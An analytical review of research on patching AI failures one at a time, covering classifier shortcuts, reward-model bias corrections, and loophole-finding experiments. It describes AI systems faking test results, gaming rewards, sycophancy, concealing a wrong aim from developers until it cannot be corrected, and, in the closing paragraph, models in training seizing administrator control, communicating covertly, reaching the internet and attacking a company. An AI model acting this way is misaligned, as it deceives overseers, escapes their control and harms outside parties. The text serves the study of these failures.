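In Alavi's experiments, a patch could make a network rely on marks that were already in the pictures, whereas a policy that searches for reward may respond to a patch with behaviour nobody has seen before. People call both failures whac-a-mole, but they are distinct and need different remedies.

### Shifted reliance and new routes

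William James drew this distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, but Romeo can change his path to reach the same end.

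A classifier that loses the background cue and then makes more mistakes because of the object is more like the filings. It already used both cues, and the patch left the object with more influence. This is shifted reliance, because the classifier isn't using the object to achieve what it once achieved with the background. The remedy is to cover the object cue as well.

In the other kind of failure, the system keeps the same aim and finds a new way to achieve it. Suppose a coding agent aims to make tests pass, and its developers stop it from deleting failing tests. It might then write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the developers block that too, the agent may just find a third way, so a lasting fix has to change the aim or make honest work the best way to achieve it.

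The two failures can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent deletes tests in 30 per cent of hard tasks and fakes the answers in 10 per cent, and a penalty on deletion raises faking to 35 per cent. The agent may have had two separate habits, and training strengthened the second. Or its goal may have been to pass the tests all along, and it switched to the next best method.

It also matters which part of the system adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count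 as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting when training ends.

In UrbanCars, too, the classifier adapted only during training. The classifier results are therefore most relevant to cases where developers retrain a system after a patch, and are much weaker evidence about how a finished system responds to a new obstacle. This distinction is less clear for language models, because a model with fixed weights can still read an error message and try something else.

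### The preconditions in four settings

Yudkowsky's argument depends on three conditions: a search, too many alternatives to check, and no exact understanding of what people value. The table shows how these conditions apply to a classifier and to three of the systems that worry pessimists.

| Setting | Is there a search? | Are there too many alternatives to check? | Is an exact grasp of the intended aim missing? |
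|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in training | Yes, until training ends | Not in UrbanCars, but yes in ordinary photographs | Partly |
| Policy trained against a reward model | Yes in training, perhaps afterwards | Yes | Usually |
| Person looking for jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the defender's side |
| Agent with a misgeneralized goal | Only if it plans | Not in simple games, but yes in open-ended work | Yes, even if the reward is exact |

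The classifier only partly meets the last condition, because its labels are correct but don't show which feature to use. Alavi points out that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on which feature will stay reliable. Those data alone can't determine which explanation is right, whatever method is used.

A reward model may leave out something people care about or judge it wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both as errors in the proxy, but adds that a simple score doesn't make hacking inevitable, because a single number can rank answers perfectly for a particular task. Hacking requires both an error in the score and an optimizer that can exploit it.

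Researchers disagree about whether the finished policy keeps searching for reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, argues that trained agents will not primarily value reward. On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines led it to recognise rubbish and put it away. If something blocked those routines, the robot would have no particular reason to look for other sources of reward. Such a policy could meet the search condition during training but not in use.

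People looking for jailbreaks are the closest match to the argument. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky calls law-abiding humans poor analogies for mathematical algorithms, but here humans do the searching. Their aim lies outside the model, so retraining the model can't change it. Defenders can make success slower or more expensive, and some attackers will give up, which the AI Yudkowsky describes can't do.

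The last setting shows that an exact reward doesn't ensure that an agent learns what its designers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Yudkowsky's chess program avoids endless patches because it has the exact definition of a win. The key collector's designers also had an exact definition of success, but their agent still learned to gather surplus keys.

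Such an agent meets the search condition if it chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to keys. If it only has a habit of walking towards keys, a locked door might stop it. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how much policies without a built-in planner plan in this way.

### How the differences change the prediction

**A policy can find new strategies.** A classifier shifts weight among cues in its data, so a developer who keeps patching them may eventually cover them all. There are far more strategies made of several steps than there are cues. An agent that takes six steps, with ten possible actions at each, has a million possible sequences, and banning one of the ten actions still leaves 531,441. Most of them will be useless, but nobody could check them all, which favours the view that patching proxies one at a time will fail.

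An agent also has to find a strategy before it can use it. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay on which motives training favours, many current models probably finish training without using hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Penalising a crude hack a few times early in training could extend this protection, because the model may stop trying anything similar and never discover a subtle version that would have escaped the penalty.

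That protection weakens when a model can work out, by reasoning, a hack it has never tried. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, contrasts older systems, which usually found hacks by random trial and error, with newer models that often reason about how they are evaluated and cheat on purpose.

**Selection continues after the patch.** The UrbanCars researchers applied a method, trained the classifier and measured the result. A policy may go through thousands of updates with a penalty in place, and each update favours whatever behaviour is still rewarded. Wang and colleagues use "co-adaptation" for the wider cycle in which developers improve the evaluator, the policy adapts, and the same pressure may continue in a less visible form. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalizing detected misbehaviour rewards misbehaviour that supervisors miss.

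Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task earns a reward of 1 if it passes, and a monitor gives zero to any cheating it catches:

| Approach | Chance of passing the tests (%) | Average reward without a monitor | Chance of being caught (%) | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Crude hack | 100 | 1.00 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Subtle hack | 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.81 |

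The monitor gives the crude hack the lowest average reward, but training now favours the subtle one. If the monitor caught half of the subtle hacks, their average reward would fall to 0.45 and training would favour honest work. Continuous selection therefore makes an incomplete patch worse than it first appears, but it strengthens honest behaviour once honest work has the highest average reward.

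**Greater capability can make a wrong goal more harmful.** A classifier that gets better at detecting the core feature can use it in more pictures, so its shortcuts matter less. In a system with a wrong goal, an improvement that would normally help it generalise can instead do harm. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts the reward. If the reward predictions are biased, better predictions about the world help the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently.

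More capable models can also carry out more difficult hacks. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes many that would have been too hard for any model from before 2024. But in many cases, the model hacked after trying and failing to do the task properly. If a more capable model raised its honest success rate in the example from 60 to 85 per cent, honest work would beat the subtle hack even with the original monitor. This benefit may not last, because developers give more capable models harder tasks, whose results are harder to check.

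**Rewards can be wrong.** In UrbanCars, a classifier that recognised every car and ignored everything else would get full marks. In reinforcement learning, the intended behaviour may not earn the highest reward. If 3 of 100 tests contain mistakes, a program that does what the user wants passes 97, while one that also returns the wrong answers required by the 3 faulty tests passes all 100. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concludes that, in general, when the reward is flawed, the motives developers want are not the ones training favours most.

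This is probably the most important difference for the end-state claim. Covering every shortcut in a classifier leaves the core feature as the best remaining guide to the label, but blocking every known hack in a policy may still leave a reward that favors the wrong behavior. The closest classifier experiments are the ones with faulty edits, where a small share of such edits could ruin an incomplete patch.

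However, training usually stops before the motive that earns the most reward has replaced all the others. A model may start with a strong tendency to do what people ask, learned from human writing or earlier training, and keep most of it even though this loses a little reward. The model may also learn a few narrow bad habits that earn the remaining reward, such as faking answers only when a test is plainly wrong.

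**Developers can explain a rule to a language model**, but they can't tell an image classifier like ResNet-50 why it should ignore fire hydrants. Yudkowsky grants that if an AI's concept of "low-value" covered everything that really is low-value, a single instruction would exclude all the bad strategies. If language models have learned much of this concept from human text, as many optimists think, such an instruction could replace many separate patches.

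Developers can also change the instructions. If they can't stop a training task from rewarding a hack, they can tell the model that the hack is allowed in that task. The model then earns its reward by following instructions rather than breaking them. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep a flawed reward from teaching the model a general habit of disobedience.

But a model can use an explanation without sharing the purpose behind it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs whose main aim is to do well in training and evaluation. Developers could redirect such an AI with very little training, or perhaps just by describing a new reward in the prompt, because it only has to update its beliefs about what earns reward. The AI would respond quickly to a patch, but it would also quickly find whatever the new reward doesn't measure.

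### Keeping an aim and hiding it

An agent that understands its developers may not need a new route. It could behave as they want until they can no longer change it, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls deceptive alignment. In the paper's example, developers want a robot on a small grid to go to corner A, but the robot aims to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The developers can modify it only after the first two runs.

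If the robot goes to B on its first run, the developers correct its aim and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on its first two runs, they don't correct it, and it can go to B on the last three.

In this story, one visible mistake would be enough for the developers to fix the robot's aim permanently, but the robot never makes one, so they never fix it. Concealment is therefore a different problem from whac-a-mole, in which each patch leads to another visible failure. A robot that conceals the wrong aim would have the same record of failures as a robot with the right aim.

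The paper gives three conditions for this to happen:

- The agent's aim must extend beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it has no reason to protect the aim and simply goes to B.
- It must know that training selects for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end, whether because training finishes or because of something it does.

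The paper says it is unclear when training would produce such a lasting aim. The most plausible case is a task that requires planning across episodes. A classifier that sorts pictures of cars meets none of the conditions. A test can still miss its shortcuts, as happened with all eight in some of Alavi's runs, but a better measurement was enough to find them.

More varied training might expose a wrong aim before an agent learns to hide it. For every wrong aim that training could reach more easily than the intended one, developers would need a situation in which the two lead to different actions. The paper uses the length of an aim's description in bits as a rough measure of how hard it is to reach. About a thousand descriptions are shorter than 10 bits and about a million are shorter than 20, so the number of easier wrong aims grows exponentially with the length of the intended aim's description.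 But one situation can rule out many wrong aims, so developers would not need a separate one for each.

With enough variety in training, an agent probably has to represent the intended aim in some form, but it could represent it merely as a fact about what its developers want. Each patch would then teach the agent more about what they check without changing what it pursues.

Ngo and colleagues describe a less demanding kind of concealment, which needs no plan that outlasts training. A policy could behave well most of the time and exploit a flaw only when it predicts that nobody will notice. They cite an early precursor in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, pause an unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection against visible misbehaviour was enough to produce this, so the organisms didn't have to understand the researchers' purpose.

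Developers can accidentally select for AIs that conceal their motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a test in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that cares only about reward accepts, even if it knows they will retrain it as a result, while one that wants to keep its influence after release refuses. If developers fix or discard every model that accepts, they will remove the reward-seekers and may keep a model that is hiding its desire for influence.

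Hiding is difficult, though, because the AI must tell tests from real opportunities, and a single misjudgement could expose it. Working out how to protect a long-term aim also takes extra reasoning, which training may penalise when a simpler motive would earn the same reward. The possibility of concealment makes a clean record weak evidence about a sufficiently capable agent, but it doesn't show that agents that hide their aims are likely. The classifier experiments have no bearing on that question.

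### Telling the two failures apart

An old test of whether something has an aim is to block one way of reaching it and see whether it finds another. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one instead, and some physiologists concluded that it was acting for a purpose. James declined to judge whether they were right. In some cases the frog only moved the stump through the air, and the switch to the left foot could also be a second reflex that takes over when the first one fails.

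The same doubt applies to an AI that changes its method after one patch, because it may already have had a second habit. Developers can reduce the doubt by measuring the model's existing habits, then blocking several routes in turn without retraining it. Shifted reliance is the better explanation if each block only makes an old habit more prominent. If the model instead reaches the same result each time by methods it never used in training, it probably has an aim. Redwood Research likewise treats novel hacks as a sign that an AI is actively looking for ways to score well.

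A more direct test leaves the routes open and changes what the model thinks they lead to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

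grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

A model that writes in one style from habit does so in both copies, so its gap is near zero, while a model that follows the grader switches styles and has a large positive gap. The test sets the grader against the developer because a model might otherwise adopt the rewarded style in the belief that everyone wants it. As a check, the researchers tested a model trained to hack rewards. Its gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

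They also tested successive versions of an OpenAI model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and the gap tended to grow. This suggests that shifted reliance describes such models less well as training continues. The change is not complete, since in May 2026 Redwood Research still described the misbehaviour of current AIs as somewhat incoherent.

A large gap would be a warning about patches in particular, because training such a model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward, not its preferences, as Højmark and colleagues note. But the test can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The gap could be the same for a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect a hidden aim.

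## Correcting reward models one bias at a time

Correcting a reward model's biases is the closest parallel in current AI training to the UrbanCars experiments, except that a policy also searches for ways to increase its reward.

### A penalty on long answers

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested whether correcting one bias can shift a policy towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, against an openly available reward model from the Skywork family, and took off points for length:

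reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

With λ at 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The team trained the model four times at each of three settings. All figures in the table except length are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
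| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

The answers got shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the heavier penalty cut accuracy on trivia questions from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty had little effect on either, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words. Other studies have found that reward models already favour answers that sound confident.

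The run is better evidence that the patch did harm than that it swapped one bias for another. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the widening gap came from extra mistakes. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for the final accuracy of 29 to 52 per cent. The team did not check whether the penalised model refused more questions, or whether confidence had come to matter more to its reward. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

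Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, did not change significantly, although rewarding brevity might have increased it. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model was already too sycophantic to get much worse, but a rate of 65 per cent left room for an increase.

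### What counts as substitution

Lamparth and colleagues define reward bias substitution as a correction to one bias that moves the pressure of training onto another. They classify each correction by its effect on the true quality of the policy's answers and on the biases it did not target:

| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
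| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The UrbanCars runs that used labels for one cue look most like contaminated successes, because errors moved to the other cue but accuracy on the hardest pictures rose.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of test answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't tell these outcomes apart. Their proof uses a reward model that adds up three features of an answer. Call them length, confidence and correctness, and suppose that only correctness matters. The correction removes length from the sum. In this model, its effects on the trained policy are:

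change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) ÷ β

change in correctness = −(correlation between length and correctness) ÷ β

Here β measures how strongly training holds the policy to the starting model, and the correlations are those in the starting model's answers. Suppose β is 1. If length and correctness have a correlation of −0.5, so that longer answers tend to be wrong, the correction raises correctness by 0.5. If the correlation is +0.5, the correction lowers correctness by 0.5.

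The same correction can therefore produce a success, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection, depending on which of four starting models with different correlations is trained. The scores on the fixed test set are identical in all four cases, because the test answers and the reward model are the same. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not show which outcome to expect. This holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from that model, developers can reweight them to estimate what training will do, although the estimate is poor when training leads to answers the model rarely gave before.

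The equations also count against the idea that pressure removed from one bias must shift to another. The corrected reward gives confidence the same weight as before, and confidence, like any other bias, changes only if it is correlated with length in the model's answers. Similarly, in Alavi's classifier results, a patch could cause new errors without making the remaining shortcut more salient.

The definition of substitution is also broader than the whac-a-mole effect, because it counts any change in another bias, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second bias gets weaker. The theorem still holds, because reversing the sign of one correlation would make that bias stronger.

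A better check is to train a policy on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select answers, and then compare the results with those from the original. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this distinguishes the outcomes if developers can measure true quality and every relevant bias. In practice, developers can rule out substitution only among the biases they thought to measure, and the full list may be long. A separate audit of the reward model used in the length experiment tested 17 suspected biases and found 10 features that the reward model rewarded but a stronger model disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from named officials.

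Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from re-tests by Lamparth's team. Twelve others reported better answers but did not track enough other biases, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect on quality. The survey therefore reveals a gap in the evidence but doesn't establish that substitution is common.

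### A correction that passed its own test

One re-test was of a method that fits a curve to a reward model's scores as a function of answer length, then subtracts that curve from the scores. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success.

That figure pools answers to different questions, but a policy only chooses between answers to the same question. A reward model could prefer the shorter answer every time and still show no overall correlation between length and score, if the questions that need long answers also happen to get higher scores. Lamparth and colleagues therefore had a small language model write 64 answers to each question and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Within questions, the average strength of the correlation had risen slightly, from 0.103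 to 0.116. The four newer reward models now all favoured shorter answers on everyday requests but longer ones on school maths problems.

The correction had mixed and mostly small effects on quality. On everyday requests, the answers chosen after the correction did slightly worse than those chosen before it for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for one. The largest loss was in maths, where the share of correct answers among those chosen by one reward model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The test is evidence that a length bias can survive a correction in another form. It does not show whether the correction created a different bias, because the team did not measure other biases.

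### When a correction goes too far

The developers of several newer reward models chose their training data to remove the usual bias toward long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that this can leave the opposite bias. For each school maths problem in a set, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise answer of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a good reward model should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

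An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, did little better than chance on the concise answers but usually preferred the padded ones. Several newer models made the reverse mistake and more often chose the short wrong answer when the correct one was padded. This was the original length shortcut in reverse rather than a new shortcut, and a developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would miss it.

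Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error by changing the reward model's activations, the list of numbers it computes for an answer before turning them into a score. They averaged the activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The resulting direction, p, is roughly the way the activations move as an answer gets wordier. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations, h, that lies along p:

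corrected h = h − (p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected activations are (0, 4). The score can no longer depend on the first number, and the second number is unchanged. The correction needs only a small amount of labelled data and no retraining.

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correction cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across all five reward models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which makes sense if the model had been penalising length too much. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to everyday requests, the correction improved the choices of four of the five. For the fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI, the new choices won 46.2 per cent of comparisons with the original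 ones.

The right amount of correction varies from model to model. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A good reward model should prefer high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and low confidence when it can't. The table gives the correlation between the confidence each model preferred and whether it identified the correct answer, so higher is better.

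| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A preference for confident answers is partly a bias and partly a reflection of useful information the reward model has learned, and the correction removes some of both. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of strengths whenever a correction lowers quality. If a weaker version improves on the original reward, the correction was too strong, but if no strength helps, it is removing something useful.

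Length can be useful too, because some questions need long answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe a comparison by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two ways to correct for length bias. Without correction, the policy's answers averaged 261 tokens. Balancing the training data so that length no longer predicted people's preferences cut the average to 125, and an AI judge preferred the corrected answers in 25 per cent of cases and the uncorrected ones in 45 per cent. Letting the reward for length vary with the question cut the average to 228, and the judge preferred the corrected answers in 37 per cent of cases and the uncorrected ones in 28 per cent. A patch can therefore fail because it discards a partly useful feature, whether or not any other bias grows.

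Removing a direction did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with information the reward model needs.

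### Correcting several biases together

Correcting biases one after another can work as well as correcting them together. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if each correction subtracts a feature's contribution from a fixed score, the final reward is the same whether developers make the corrections together or one at a time, in any order. This no longer holds if developers recalculate each correction after the previous one or use different methods for different biases. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for length, position in a list and uncertainty all at once. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent, the same as after removing length alone.

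Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) test joint correction on a larger scale in *HARVE*. They built 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and one containing one of 13 kinds of deliberate flaw. Many concern law and compliance. In one kind, the flawed answer omits the caveats that a careful lawyer would include, and one reward model preferred the careful version in only 21 per cent of those pairs.

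For each of eight reward models, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four professional categories in which it did worst. In each category, they took training pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher and found the direction from the good answers' activations to the flawed answers' activations. They then reduced the model's sensitivity to all these directions together. HARVE changes the weights that turn activations into a score, but at full strength this is mathematically equivalent to removing the directions from the activations all at once.

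The categories left out of the edit are the important test for whac-a-mole. Judging from the published results, the reward models went from preferring the good answer in about 62 per cent of pairs to about 86 per cent in the targeted categories, although the paper's text gives a smaller average gain of 21.1 points. In the other categories, the average rose only from about 80 to 81 per cent. Five models improved there and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points. The edit therefore did little harm outside its targets but also brought little improvement there, and a developer would still have to find the other flaws.

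Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. The biggest model preferred sound answers to polished but flawed ones 88 per cent of the time before the edits and 83 per cent after. On a separate benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety, seven of the eight models improved overall, but one dropped from 36 to 29 per cent in maths. That benchmark is not a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues considered it when choosing the strength of each edit.

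A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why correcting a single surface feature can fail to help. They split each direction into a style-related part, estimated by comparing long and short good answers, and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered performance in the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, and by 15 points in one model. Removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, while removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The parts evidently interact, so a developer who corrects only the most visible one may gain nothing.

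HARVE did not train a policy on any of the edited reward models. All its results come from fixed pairs of answers, so the theorem about fixed tests applies, and the edits could still lead to substitution once a policy is trained to get high scores.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did train policies. Their method begins with a contest between two networks. The Hacker is a language model that looks for answers the reward model overrates, and the Auditor learns to recognise such answers from the reward model's activations. The Hacker is also rewarded for escaping detection, so the Auditor keeps training on new exploits. The Auditor also trains on stored exploits that it previously missed, which helps keep it from forgetting them.

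While a new policy is then being trained, the finished Auditor estimates the probability that each answer is genuine. The training program multiplies the answer's reward by that probability raised to a chosen power, and a higher power makes the system stricter. With a power of 1, an answer with an original reward of 10 and an estimated 20 per cent chance of being genuine gets a reward of 2.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. With the Auditor, the rate rose only to 36.4 per cent, and the policy was almost as helpful (78.6 against 79.2). In a test of length bias, ordinary training lengthened answers from 142 to 341 tokens, while the Auditor kept them to 157 and improved their match with reference summaries. The Auditor also reduced cheating on code tests, though not to the level before reinforcement learning.

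Beigi and colleagues also tried the more usual patch of retraining the reward model on the exploits the Hacker had found. That left sycophancy at 43.1 per cent, a large improvement on ordinary training. The Auditor, a detector that had learned what the exploits had in common, reduced sycophancy further, but patching the known exploits achieved most of the gain.

The method also had some effect on biases left out of training. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped to suppress others, and a Hacker trained only to cheat on code became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic without being rewarded for it. Lamparth and colleagues add that, in the same work, length and sycophancy exploits occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's activations, and a policy trained to use one did more of the other. If biases rise together, correcting one could weaken the other, the reverse of whac-a-mole.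 But in the Reddit replies, flattery appeared to go with shorter answers, so the direction of the link seems to depend on the models and on how researchers measure it.

Three kinds of exploit are too few to show that an Auditor would catch a kind nobody has thought of. The Auditor also stops learning before the new policy starts training. Beigi and colleagues expect it to keep working because the Hacker, unlike an ordinary policy, was trained to fool it. But training could favour exploits that the Auditor misses and the Hacker did not find.

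## Closing reward hacks one at a time during training

Developers usually close a reward hack when they notice it and then continue training. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, adding a new patch for every exploit before the next round of training.

### Training against a growing list of patches

Their test bed, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as air fares, tax and drug patents. The team made 32 of them by taking real regulations and removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the team planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

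The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, then writes a plan. In the air-fare system, a plan earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions in the plan and scores them. Nobody asks the policy to look for loopholes. When a plan exploits one, Gemini writes a patch against it in ordinary language, which the policy sees in the next round.

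The reward for a plan depends on the patches, on the best score so far and on the other plans in the same round:

- 0 if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed
- 0.5 + rank if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far
- 1 + rank if it is valid and beats the best score so far

Rank runs from 0 to 1 and compares the plan's score with those of the other valid plans. The policy wrote six plans in each of ten rounds. The team then counted how many of the real or planted loopholes it had used, and compared this with three ways of getting 60 plans from the same model without training it:

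| Method | Real loopholes found (%) | Planted loopholes found (%) | Loopholes found in invented worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no patches | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Ten rounds with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

During training, the model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that real amendments had closed, but the untrained model found 53.75 per cent without seeing any patches. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. Much of the rediscovery therefore seems to come from what the model already knew or could work out, rather than from training against patches. The real loopholes are public knowledge, so the model had probably read about some of them.

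The drug-patent system is one example of a series of patches. In the United States, a drug company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay the competitor's approval by 30 months. The first patch stopped companies from stacking these delays, as Congress had done in 2003. The next ones limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches restricted tactics such as switching patients to a slightly altered drug, which Congress has debated but not banned. This resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with the law, in which people respond to a ban by finding a similar practice that is still legal. But the policy may have been following a history it had read about, and Liu and colleagues describe the match between the order of the patches and the historical order as only a tendency.

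### A hundred rounds

The team extended training to 100 rounds in five of the systems based on real rules:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches by the end | Round with the best score (from 0) | Pass rate in the last round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0 |
| Air fares | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
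| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout the 100 rounds, as pessimists would expect. Most systems reached their best score early. Later plans often scored lower but kept the same mechanism, reworded to fit the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact.

But the running total of loopholes can only go up, so it doesn't show whether exploits became rarer. The lower scores suggest they became less rewarding. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems. If passing means breaking no patch, the patches had either blocked everything the policy could generate or become so broad that they also blocked legitimate plans. One round of a few plans is too little to tell which.

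The reward also made a good outcome unlikely, because it gave a bonus for beating the previous record and nothing for respecting the purpose of a rule. A traveller who bought an ordinary ticket would score less than one who exploited the fare system. In a programming task, honest work can earn full marks, so closing enough hacks can make honest work the best strategy. SocioHack tests patching when the reward still favours the wrong behaviour. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the policy eventually found.

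A person who understood why a loophole worked might write one broad rule where Gemini wrote several narrow ones, but the experiments did not test this. The results are therefore stronger evidence against automatic, wording-level patches than against patches in general.

Gemini also judged whether a plan used the same loophole that a real amendment had closed. Its answer matched the human one in 93 of 100 sampled cases, although the first two human annotators had agreed in only 83. A bigger problem is that one plan can match many amendments. A single air-fare plan combined several tricks and matched nine of the ten amendments. A high total can therefore come from one broad plan, and doesn't necessarily mean that the policy moved to a new loophole each time a patch closed an old one.

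When asked to check its own work, the policy flagged only 37 per cent of its loopholes as exploitative. It did better on exploits that involved obvious legal or ethical issues than on those that depended on ambiguous procedures or on how several institutions' rules interacted. Developers who relied on these reports would leave most of the loopholes unpatched.

### Repairs to real training environments

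A case at OpenAI in 2026 fits the pessimists' story better than anything in SocioHack. Rogero (2026) describes it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' administrator access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

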